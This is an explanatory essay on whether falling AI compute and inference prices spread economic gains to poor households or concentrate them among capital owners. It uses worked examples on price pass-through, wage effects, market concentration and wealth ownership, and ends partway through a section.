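# Cheap AI Compute and Economic Inequality: Whether the Gains Reach the Poor

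## What cheap compute is and how to tell whether the poor gain

Compute is the processing capacity that AI systems run on. It consists of specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, and the electricity that powers them. Developers use compute for training, the long calculation that produces an AI model, and for inference, which is running the finished model each time someone sends it a request. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all users, while every request adds to the inference bill. The inference cost of a given task has been falling several-fold a year, and economists disagree about who benefits. A poor family may end up better off, worse off or about the same, depending on what it buys, what its members do for a living and what they own.

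### Why an AI task gets cheaper

Companies sell inference by the token, a small chunk of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. Customers pay for both the tokens they send in and the tokens the model produces. Many models also generate "reasoning" tokens, intermediate working that the user never sees, and OpenAI bills for these as output. The price per token is therefore a poor guide to the price of completing a task, since a model with cheap tokens that generates ten pages of hidden working can cost more per answer than a model with more expensive tokens that generates less text. A better measure is the price at fixed ability, which is the cost on a given date of getting a set level of performance from the cheapest model that reaches it.

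*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares how many output tokens two OpenAI models used to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three.

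Some of the fall in price comes from chips, because each new generation does more calculation per dollar. More of it comes from the models. Developers train small models to imitate the output of large ones (distillation), teach them to reason in fewer steps, and reduce the arithmetic needed per token. The rest comes from competition, which leads sellers to cut their margins.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Firms that host such a model cannot charge much above cost, so its price trend mostly reflects technical change, and any faster fall among closed models suggests shrinking margins. They found that prices fell by a total factor of five to ten a year. After dividing out the falling price of chips, they attributed about a threefold gain each year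 to better models and software. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also ranks software first and attributes practically none of the fall to chips, but Du's software figure is a residual, so it includes anything the cost breakdown fails to explain.

Price lists show the effect of competition most clearly. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and planned to raise the price to $3 in September. In August it dropped the increase, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models of the day was rising.

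### The terms for who gets what

Economists split a country's income into a labour share, which goes to people for their work, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of buildings, machines, land and companies. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) uses an International Labour Organization series that counts wages, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's earnings that rewards their work. Including self-employed earnings matters in poor countries, where many people work for themselves.

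The labour share in US nonfarm business fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then reported a further drop in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Most of the decline came before 2010, long before chatbots were widely used.

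The labour share is an imperfect measure of how the poor are doing, because it includes chief executives' salaries and leaves out the returns on a retired bus driver's pension fund. Still, a shift in income from pay to profit mostly benefits richer households, because ownership is very unequal. The bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59%, according to *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech by Federal Reserve Governor Barr (2026).

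Real income is income measured by what it can buy, so it rises if pay rises or prices fall. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would be willing to pay for something and what they do pay. Someone who would pay $15 for a service that costs $10 has a surplus of $5, and if the price drops to $1, the surplus becomes $14. Gross domestic product counts only the money that changes hands, so a free chatbot adds little to it.

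Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated that surplus in *What is Generative AI Worth?* In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a payment drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share who accepted each amount to estimate an average value of $124.50 a month and a total of $172 billion a year. By comparison, worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was around $14 billion in 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that the total value had reached $183 billion by July 2026, with new users accounting for the growth.

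However, the median in the March survey was only about $11, so half of users would have given up the tools for that much or less, and a minority of keen users accounts for most of the total. The question was also hypothetical. Even if the surplus is real, it can't be used to pay rent, because a household that values its chatbot at $124 a month does not have another $124 to spend.

In economics, rent is income that goes to the owner of something scarce because its supply cannot easily grow, such as a field at the edge of a city. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, extend the term to innovators, whose rent is whatever they earn beyond the cost of innovating. An AI developer has to recover the cost of training from its margin on inference, so a high margin is not all rent.

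### Following nine dollars

When something becomes cheaper to produce, the saving can go to buyers as lower prices, to workers as higher pay, to owners as profit, or to the holders of something scarce as rent. Suppose an AI service drafts letters and fills in forms, and the cost of serving one subscriber falls from $10 a month to $1. Nobody would subscribe at $30 a month, and each dollar off that price brings in another 1,000 subscribers.

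If many firms sell the same service, competition keeps the price equal to cost, so the price falls by the full $9. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a report for the British competition authority, gives this textbook result, which holds when unit costs stay the same as output grows. The people who were already paying save $9 each. Another 9,000 people, for whom $10 was too much, now subscribe and gain less than $9 each. Someone who values the service at $4, for example, gains $3. If the old price was keeping poor people out, they are among these new subscribers.

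A single seller facing the same customers passes on only half of the saving to subscribers. Its most profitable price is $20 when its cost is $10, and $15.50 when its cost is $1.

| | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $10, then $1 | $20, then $15.50 |
| Subscribers | 20,000, then 29,000 | 10,000, then 14,500 |
| Buyers' monthly gain | $220,500 | $55,125 |
| Owners' monthly gain | $0 | $110,250 |

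Owners gain two dollars for every dollar that buyers gain, and buyers get a quarter of what competition would have given them. But the one-half rule depends on demand being a straight line. RBB Economics also work through a case in which a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by 2%. A monopolist then charges twice its cost, so if its cost fell from $10 to $1, its price would fall from $20 to $2, which is twice the saving. Economists have seldom measured the shape of demand in practice, so showing that an AI company has market power is not enough to show how much of a saving it keeps.

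Suppose a clerk does the same paperwork by hand for $8 a month per client. When the AI service cost $10, the clerk was cheaper. Once competing firms sell it for $1, the clients switch, and each saves $7 a month while the clerk loses $8 per client. If the clerk finds other work that pays as well, the clients gain and the clerk loses nothing. If the new work pays $5 for the same hours, the clerk loses $3 and the client still gains $7. If there is no new work, the clerk's loss is bigger than the client's saving for as long as the unemployment lasts. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the winners from a new technology normally gain more than the losers lose, so compensation is possible in principle, though nothing in the market makes the winners pay it.

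The same tool can also raise pay. A clerk who buys the service for $1 per client and still charges the old price of $8 keeps $7 per client, and can serve many more clients in the same hours. Once other clerks with the same tool start charging less, most of that $7 goes to the clients. To keep the higher pay, the clerk needs something rivals lack, perhaps a licence or a skill the software does not have.

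Electricity prices complicate all of these cases. Suppose that 40 cents of the new $1 goes on power, and that data centres grow faster than anyone can build power stations, so the price of electricity rises by 15%. The service then costs 6 cents more to run, and a subscriber still saves $8.94 on it. But a household with a $60 monthly power bill now pays $9 more for the same electricity. This cancels the subscriber's saving and leaves a household that never subscribed $9 poorer, and nobody could see either loss from the price of AI. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of power stations that were already running, whose costs may not have changed.

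Korinek and Stiglitz consider the extreme case of this, in which machines can reproduce every kind of labour. Growth is then eventually limited by whatever nobody can reproduce, such as land, and its owners absorb all the gains while real wages fall. Electricity is a milder case because people can build more power stations, so the rent lasts only until they are built.

### Three yardsticks

Whether the poor gain depends on the measure. The first is their absolute living standard, meaning real income plus whatever they get free or for less than it is worth to them. The second is their share of income within their own country. In the United States in 2024, according to Barr, the poorest fifth of households received 3% of income and the richest fifth received 52%. The whole distribution is usually summarized by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1,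 where one person has all of it. The third measure is the gap between poor and rich countries.

A poor household can become better off while its share of total income falls. For example, a cleaner's household might have $1,000 a month and a shareholder's household $5,000. Cheap AI lowers the price of everything they buy by 10%. The cleaner's pay does not change, while dividends raise the shareholder's household income to $7,000. The cleaner's $1,000 now buys what $1,111 used to buy, an 11% gain, but that household's share of the two households' combined income has dropped from 16.7% to 12.5%. For two households, the Gini coefficient is the difference between their incomes divided by twice the sum, so it cannot exceed 0.5. Here it rises from 0.33 to 0.375.

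The 10% price cut left the Gini coefficient unchanged because it helped both households in proportion. Lower prices narrow inequality only when the poor spend a larger share of their budget on the things that got cheaper. The $9 saving would narrow it if both households subscribed, because $9 is 0.9% of the cleaner's income and less than 0.2% of the shareholder's. Korinek and Stiglitz instead expect the benefit of lower prices to go disproportionately to people who already have spending power. The disagreement is about who buys the cheaper products and how much they buy.

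Something like the two households has already happened to the world's workers, though on a smaller scale. According to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024), output per hour grew by 58% between 2004 and 2024 and labour income by 53%, so workers ended up much better off but with a smaller share of the total. Korinek and Stiglitz describe an extreme version in which machines do a growing part of all work, the labour share goes to zero, and wages stay exactly where they were. They say this would not be too bad for workers if workers cared only about their absolute income, an assumption many people would not accept.

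The ratio of a rich country's income to a poor country's can fall while the dollar gap between them grows. Suppose income per person is $2,000 in a poor country and $60,000 in a rich one, and in one year it grows by 5% in the poor country and 2% in the rich one. The rich country goes from 30 times as rich to about 29 times as rich, but the gap widens from $58,000 to $59,100. Economists who talk about catch-up growth are referring to the ratio.

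Where the owners live also matters. If the monopolist in the example is American and the subscriber is Kenyan, the subscriber saves $4.50 a month, while the monopolist's larger gain counts as American income. The Kenyan is better off, but Kenya may have fallen further behind the United States. A country's average income can also catch up without its poorest people getting any of the money.

Some economists and technologists expect falling prices to spread the gains, roughly as in the competitive case. Others think the outcome depends on who owns capital, and expect profit and rent to take most of the saving while wages lag. A third group thinks it depends on public policy, through taxes, competition law, schooling and public services. The groups disagree about whether earlier cheap technologies reached the poor, whether poor people can afford AI and use it, and how much low earners gain when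 they do. They also disagree about whether electricity and other scarce inputs keep costs from falling, what happens to wages, and whether poor countries can still catch up.

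## The case that falling prices spread the gains

People who expect cheap AI to help the poor usually argue that the cost of an AI task falls quickly and competition forces sellers to cut their prices to match, so anyone with a phone gets help that only rich people could once afford. They also expect businesses to use AI to make other things more cheaply. Over time, they argue, most of that saving goes into wages, because investors keep adding machines and buildings until capital earns only its usual return. They think it matters little that a few companies own the data centres, since competition stops those companies from keeping the gains.

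### Altman's version

The best-known advocate is Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months and that lower prices lead to much more use. That rate is at the top of the five-to-tenfold range in *The Price of Progress*. Altman compares AI to the transistor, the tiny switch inside every electronic device. Transistors became cheap and went into almost everything, and people now rarely think about the companies that make them. He hopes that by 2035 anyone will be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 had combined.

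Altman argued in *The Gentle Singularity*, written four months later, that prices should keep falling because the cost of AI should approach the cost of the electricity it runs on once machines do most of the work of building data centres. The average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, so at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour a dollar of electricity would cover about 17,000 queries. Altman also wrote that intelligence "too cheap to meter" is "well within grasp". The phrase comes from a 1954 prediction about electricity that did not come true.

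In *Three Observations*, Altman concedes that "increasing equality does not seem technologically determined" and that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He raises one possible remedy, a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, but he also sees many ways in which pushing the cost of AI as low as possible would be enough. He predicts that many goods will become much cheaper, while land and luxury goods may become much more expensive, which would hurt people who rent their homes. *The Gentle Singularity* adds that whole classes of jobs will disappear, though Altman expects the world to get rich fast enough to consider new policies.

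Altman runs a company that sells AI, and the essays offer a forecast and an analogy. Economists and computer scientists provide better support for the view.

### How little innovators have kept

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the Yale economist William Nordhaus studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that firms captured only a tiny fraction of the benefit from the new technology they introduced. His 2004 working paper on the same question put the figure at about 2.2%.

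Nordhaus's method uses totals for the whole economy. Productivity growth indicates how much costs fall each year. If innovators kept the savings, prices would not fall with costs, and profits would take up a growing share of output. Nordhaus estimated from the data that innovators at first kept about 7% of the saving from a new innovation, and judged that this profit shrank by about 20% a year as rivals copied the innovation.

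Suppose an innovation saves society $100 every year. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about 75 cents in the eleventh, while the $100 saving continues. To compare the two streams, economists discount future money, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. The innovator's share of the total is then

initial share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + rate at which the profit shrinks).

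With a discount rate of 9%, this gives 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ 0.29, or about 2.2%.

The number is an average over half a century, and some innovators did far better. The data also end before smartphones and before a handful of internet platforms came to dominate their markets. The number does not show which buyers gained, since a saving on yachts counts the same as a saving on bread. For AI, the formula behind the number is more useful, because the result depends heavily on how fast rivals erode the profit. A developer that kept half the value of a new model for one year, until a free equivalent appeared, would end up with 4% of the total. If its profit instead shrank by 5% a year, it would end up with 32%.

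### How a productivity gain becomes higher pay

While Nordhaus's result concerns the sellers of a technology, the second argument concerns everyone who uses it. It rests on a standard result in growth theory. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and pays $60 of it to workers and $40 to the owners of machines and buildings. If AI makes everything 10% more productive, the same people and machines produce $110.

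At first workers and owners may gain 10% each, with $66 for workers and $44 for owners. But because each machine now earns 10% more, people invest in more machines until the return falls back to its usual level. The original machines then earn $40 again, which leaves $70 for the workers, a rise of nearly 17%. The new machines also make each worker a little more productive, which raises the workers' gain slightly more.

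The exact figure comes from the usual textbook formula for output, Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, where A is productivity, K is capital and L is labour. The return on capital is 0.4 × Y ÷ K, so if the return ends up where it started, capital must have grown by the same factor, g, as output. Productivity has risen by a factor of 1.1 and labour has not changed, so g = 1.1 × g^0.4, which gives g = 1.1^(1/0.6), or 1.172. Workers still receive 60% of output, so their pay rises by 17.2%.

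Owners as a group also receive 17% more, but only because they have saved and invested 17% more. The labour share stays at 60%, so this result implies a higher standard of living for the poor but not a larger share of income.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI that takes over tasks from workers. If the return on capital stays fixed, the average wage still gets the whole gain, a result they credit to the economists Caselli and Manning. They also show that the effect on wages depends heavily on the speed of investment. In one example, firms use AI on 12% of the economy's tasks by 2030, and it lowers the cost of those tasks by about a third. If capital is plentiful at a fixed return, wages end up 5.5% higher than they would have been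 without AI. With a more realistic response from investors, the return rises and wages are only 1.9% higher. If capital grows more slowly still, wages can fall.

The argument also concerns the average wage, so an electrician can gain while a clerk loses. And it assumes competition. If a single company supplies the AI that produced the extra $10 and charges $8 for it, workers get $62 instead of $70 after the owners of the other capital take their $40, a raise of about 3%.

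### Cheap models catching up with expensive ones

A company cannot charge much for its AI if a cheap alternative is nearly as good. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that "meek" models, those trained or run on a small budget, will get that good because each extra dollar spent on training buys less improvement than the one before.

They compare two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on training. The first keeps spending $1,000. The second multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year, which is roughly how fast the largest AI developers raised their spending between 2010 and 2022. Both benefit from better chips, which do 1.4 times as much calculation per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which get 2.8 times as much out of each calculation each year. The first developer's effective compute therefore almost quadruples every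 year, while the second's grows 14-fold.

They measure quality by "loss", a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Their formula is

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute, counted in single calculations. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Because the exponent is so small, doubling the compute removes only about a tenth of the loss above the floor. At the paper's rate of 10^17 calculations per dollar, the formula gives these results:

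| Year | Big spender's budget | Big spender's loss above the floor | Meek developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The gap is widest a little after year 3 and then closes, even though the big spender's lead in money keeps growing. By year 20 the big spender's budget would be about the size of the world economy's annual output, so the spending trend cannot last that long. Slower spending would only help the meek developer. The timing is less certain, because the gap peaks after about ten years with an older estimate of the exponent.

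Most poor people will never train a model, so the paper's second calculation matters more to them. It follows a user who can pay only one cent per million tokens. The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size, and on Gundlach and colleagues' cautious estimate, a fixed budget pays for a model nine times as large each year. Training compute grows with the square of a model's size, so a model ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute to train. This user therefore catches up much sooner than the meek developer and can eventually afford to run the best model available.

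The evidence they had in 2025 was thin. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the best model costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens was quickly catching up with the best model at any price. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed steady or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

The formula also describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human writing. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and train on text that other models have generated. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion holds for models trained in these ways.

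In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) narrow the claim. They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with a ceiling, such as a test score that cannot go above 100%. On a measure with no ceiling, the gap usually does not close. The exception is a measure that grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

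A cheap model can get closer to an expensive one on short tasks while falling further behind in the length of task it can finish. Suppose the cheap model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the expensive one on 0.1%, and a single mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task, the cheap model succeeds about 90% of the time and the expensive one 99%. If both later make a tenth as many mistakes, those rates rise to 99% and 99.9%, and the cheap model is good enough for most people. But the longest task each can finish half of the time grows from about 70 steps to 700 for the cheap model and from 700 to 7,000 for the expensive one, so the gap in steps is ten times wider.

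For much of what a low-income household might want from AI, a better model adds little once the result is good enough. A letter to the landlord just needs to be clear and correct. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion. But when two sides compete using AI, the one with even a slightly better model can win, so a tenant may still lose if the landlord's lawyer uses a stronger model.

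Fogelson and colleagues also point out that gaps can widen for a long time before they close, and that a leading company could keep its best algorithms secret. Cheap models would then improve more slowly, though they would still eventually catch up on measures with an upper limit.

### Whether AI will stay competitive

All of this depends on buyers being able to switch suppliers. In a July 2026 speech, Barr described two extremes. In one, competition turns AI into a cheap commodity, and start-ups and small businesses get the same quality of AI as large companies. In the other, a few firms dominate, most of the returns go to their owners, and businesses with poor access to AI fall steadily further behind those with good access. He predicted neither and added that even strong competition would not reduce inequality by itself.

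The case for expecting the second outcome comes largely from Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating intelligence* (2025). Training a leading model is a very large one-off cost, and the compute, proprietary data and specialised staff it requires are scarce.

Suppose training costs $1 billion a year and serving each customer costs $10 a year. A company with 10 million customers has to charge each of them $110 a year to cover its costs, while one with 100 million customers has to charge only $20. The larger company can undercut the smaller one and still make money. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could, and Korinek and Vipra think AI models may be moving toward natural monopoly. Once its rivals have gone, the remaining company can raise its price above $20 without losing customers to them.

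They also worry about tipping, in which one firm comes to dominate a market and stays dominant. A company with more customers can collect more data and pay for more compute, which improves its model and brings in more customers. Barr adds that AI now speeds up AI research, so the company with the best model may also improve the fastest. Another concern is vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of a supply chain. According to *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of the research, AI developers will have growing reasons to join up with chip makers and sellers of consumer products. A company that owned both the model and the phone's operating system could make rival models harder to reach.

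None of this had happened when the paper came out. In a post about the paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek describes fierce competition among large companies and start-ups, and asks whether AI will develop as digital platforms did.

In the main model of Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), a foreign company is the only supplier of AI to a country's businesses. Businesses that adopt it stop employing unskilled workers, who move into the rest of the economy and push down wages there. The supplier typically does best by raising its fees until businesses would do almost as well by going back to workers.

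In the example of the clerk who charged $8 a month per client, the client saved $7 when competing suppliers sold the AI service at its cost of $1. A monopolist can charge $7.99, which saves the client one cent and earns the monopolist $6.99, and the clerk still loses the work. If out-of-work clerks start offering to do the job for $5, the monopolist has to charge less than that, so the client saves more than $3, but only because the clerks have become poorer.

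Athey and Scott Morton describe a "double harm" to unskilled workers. These workers lose when cheap AI arrives, and they can lose again when a monopolist raises its price, because the increase makes what they buy more expensive without bringing their jobs back. The result is theoretical and depends on a single supplier whose profits leave the country. National income is higher where the profits stay and circulate widely. Athey and Scott Morton see open models and fast followers as possible limits on a supplier's power.

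### Profits and rivals so far

In the early years of the AI boom, the largest profits came from chips. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, reported net income of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion for the year to January 2025. Its gross margin was 75%, meaning that products it sold for $100 cost $25 to produce. Amazon's cloud business made $39.8 billion in operating profit on sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, though much of that had little to do with AI. According to press reports, OpenAI lost about $5 billion that year on revenue of about $3.7 billion. All three businesses have grown since, so these figures are a better guide to which of them profited than to how much they make now.

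A large margin does not by itself stop prices from falling. If Nvidia keeps charging four times its production cost and that cost halves, its price halves too. If competition eliminated the whole margin, it would cut chip prices fourfold, but only once, while the price of AI at a fixed ability has been falling five- to tenfold every year. The chip margin has therefore set buyers back by less than a year's progress. It still makes Nvidia's shareholders very rich, because the number of calculations is growing rapidly even as their profit on each one shrinks.

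Competition among AI developers still looked strong in 2026. In August, Anthropic dropped a planned price increase, which is hard to explain if its customers had no good alternatives. Open-weight models are the main check on prices. According to Fogelson and colleagues, cheaper open-weight models have matched expensive closed ones after a short delay, often less than a year. In Nordhaus's terms, the profit on a given level of ability shrinks very fast. A developer can keep a high margin only on abilities that open models have not yet matched, and poor users are the least likely to pay for those.

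Survey figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that American users keep most of the value of chatbots. Even if all of the $14 billion that consumers worldwide spent on chatbots in 2025 had come from Americans and been pure profit, sellers would have received less than 8% of the tools' total value to American users. The comparison relies on answers to hypothetical questions and leaves out sales to businesses.

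Today's low prices may also be temporary. A company that expects one firm to dominate the market has good reason to sell below cost now, win customers and raise prices later. An AI developer's losses could therefore reflect either healthy competition or a race to become the monopolist.

### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct test is to track the price and the cost of the same ability over several years. AI developers keep their costs private, but the prices of hosted open-weight models are a fair stand-in. If closed models became steadily more expensive than hosted open models of equal ability, the sellers of closed models would be keeping more of the savings from falling costs. If the ratio between the two prices stayed stable, buyers would be getting nearly all of those savings.

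Changes in the number of rivals would be even more informative. If a major developer stopped publishing its models, or two large suppliers merged, economists could check whether prices stopped falling for the abilities that only the remaining firms offered. Another warning sign would be the delay before open models catch up growing from under a year to several years, because developers could then charge high margins for much longer.

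It would also help to know whether businesses that buy AI pass their savings on to customers. A tax preparer whose costs fall by half may cut its fees or keep the difference, and the price of AI is not enough to tell which. Athey and Scott Morton say it is still an important open question how prices at each stage of the AI supply chain are linked to the prices final users pay. To answer it, economists would need price data from services that poor households use, such as tax preparation, translation and basic legal help, and would need to compare firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it late.

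The return on capital is the indicator to watch for wages, because the 17% result depends on investment bringing that return back to normal. If the return stayed high for a decade despite heavy investment in data centres, the cause would be something other than a shortage of machines, such as market power or an input that investors cannot add, and workers would be gaining less than the theory predicts.

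## The case that the gains go to those who own capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel predict that once machines can do everything that people do, nearly all income would go to whoever owns the machines, and the richest owners would keep pulling away from everyone else. In the optimistic account, investors keep adding machines until the return on capital falls back to its usual level, and workers end up with most of the gain. Trammell and Patel argue that this process will stop working under full automation.

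Trammell and Patel start from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 book in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or something like a war destroys large fortunes. His reason was that rich people save more of their income than poor people do and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

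### Why more capital has raised wages

A delivery driver with a van can do far more than one on foot, but a second van helps the same driver only when the first breaks down, and a third is almost useless. If rich people keep saving and buying vans, each van earns less and owners compete for drivers by raising their pay, which holds inequality down.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily firms can replace workers with capital. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using about 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If they use about 5% more, σ is 0.5. Economists call capital and labour gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

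The standard formula for an economy in which σ never changes is

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Y, K and L again stand for output, capital and labour. With K and L both set to 1 at the start, a is the starting capital share. If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, then

capital share ÷ labour share = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (K ÷ L)^ρ.

Suppose the capital share starts at 40%, so that the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.667, and then capital per worker doubles. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ratio halves to 0.333, which means a capital share of 25%. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and the ratio rises by a factor of √2 to 0.943, which means a capital share of about 49%. If σ is exactly 1, the formula turns into the textbook one behind the 17% wage gain, and the shares never move. For an economy that starts with $100 of output, doubling the capital gives these results:

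| σ | Output | Wages | Income from capital | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before doubling | $100 | $60 | $40 | 40% |
| 0.5 | $125 | $94 | $31 | 25% |
| 1 | $132 | $79 | $53 | 40% |
| 2 | $136 | $70 | $66 | 49% |
| Unlimited | $140 | $60 | $80 | 57% |

When σ is 0.5, the owners' income falls by $9 even though their capital has doubled. When σ is 2, they get most of the extra output, although wages still rise by 17%. Wages stay the same only in the last row, where a machine can replace a worker in any job.

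Most economists put the historical value of σ below 1. A 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which Trammell and Patel cite, covers 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and finds that, at least in the United States, capital is not a good substitute for labour. Trammell and Patel also cite the long, steady growth of the richest countries as evidence. If σ had been above 1, capital alone could have driven growth, and each new invention could have raised the growth rate permanently.

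Recent American data don't fit this picture as well. With σ below 1, accumulating capital should have lowered the capital share, but the long fall in the labour share means that the capital share has risen. Trammell and Patel mention this in a footnote but don't explain it. Technology may have caused the rise by moving tasks from people to machines, which amounts to raising a in the formula and can increase the capital share even when σ is low.

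### If machines no longer need workers

Trammell and Patel expect σ for the whole economy to rise above 1 once labour is no longer a bottleneck. Extra vans are useless without drivers, but vans that drive themselves, and that robots build and repair, stay useful however many there are. The return on capital then falls slowly as capital accumulates, and capital owners' total income keeps growing.

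If σ is 2 and capital per worker doubles ten times, the formula gives a 180-fold rise in output and a capital share of 96%. Wages rise to 13 times their starting level, so workers are very rich by today's standards, but they receive about 4% of the economy's income. If σ were 0.5, the same ten doublings would raise output by only two thirds, and workers would receive nearly all of the income.

In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work, and "absolute wages may even be very high". Their argument is therefore mainly about relative position. The formula also holds the machines' abilities fixed, so it cannot show what happens to wages while machines are taking over one job after another.

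They make no claim about when full automation will arrive, but they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose answers imply a 25% chance by 2058 and a 50% chance shortly after 2100. Those dates are probably too late, because the survey preceded much of the recent progress in AI.

### Who owns the capital

If income comes only from capital, it will be distributed like wealth, which is much more unequal than wages. According to Trammell and Patel, the American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all Americans owned the same mix of assets and wages were negligible, the country's income Gini would be about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

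The richest 1% of American households held 31.7% of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90% combined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). CBS News reports that this was the largest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989. By these figures, the top tenth held about two thirds of all wealth, more than the 59% in Barr's speech.

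People do not own the same mix of assets, and Trammell and Patel expect the assets of the rich to gain more from automation. They give this breakdown of shares in public companies held by American households in 2023:

| Households by wealth | Part of all shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Share ownership in the United States has a Gini coefficient of at least roughly 0.9. In early 2026 the poorest half of households still held only 1.1% of shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Ownership is also very uneven within the richest 1%. That group held $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, 2026), and the richest 0.1% held $13.3 trillion of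 it (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026).

Suppose AI added $1 trillion a year to the profits that reach American shareholders. Among the country's roughly 130 million households, those in the poorest half would get an average of about $170 a year, and those in the richest 1% about $415,000. The $170 is not much more than the $11 a month, or $132 a year, at which the median American user valued chatbots in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. For most poor households, AI's effect on their pay and bills will matter much more than its effect on share prices.

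Poorer families who own anything mostly own a home. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is nearly the worst asset to hold in an automated economy because it plays no part in making chips, robots or energy. Most of its value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, which matters less when nobody commutes to a job. The land itself is worth little. The median price of an American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

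Altman, by contrast, expects land to become much more expensive. Both could be right if the price of good land rises and the price of an average suburban plot does not. A family that owns its house can live in it whatever it is worth, so this part of the argument is much more about the family's position relative to shareholders than about its living standard.

Large shareholdings can also lose value. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000. A crash in AI shares would reduce measured inequality without making poor households better off.

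### Why the gap would keep growing

Unequal ownership alone would produce a high but stable level of inequality. Inequality would keep rising only if the rich also saved a larger share of their income or earned a higher return, and Trammell and Patel expect both.

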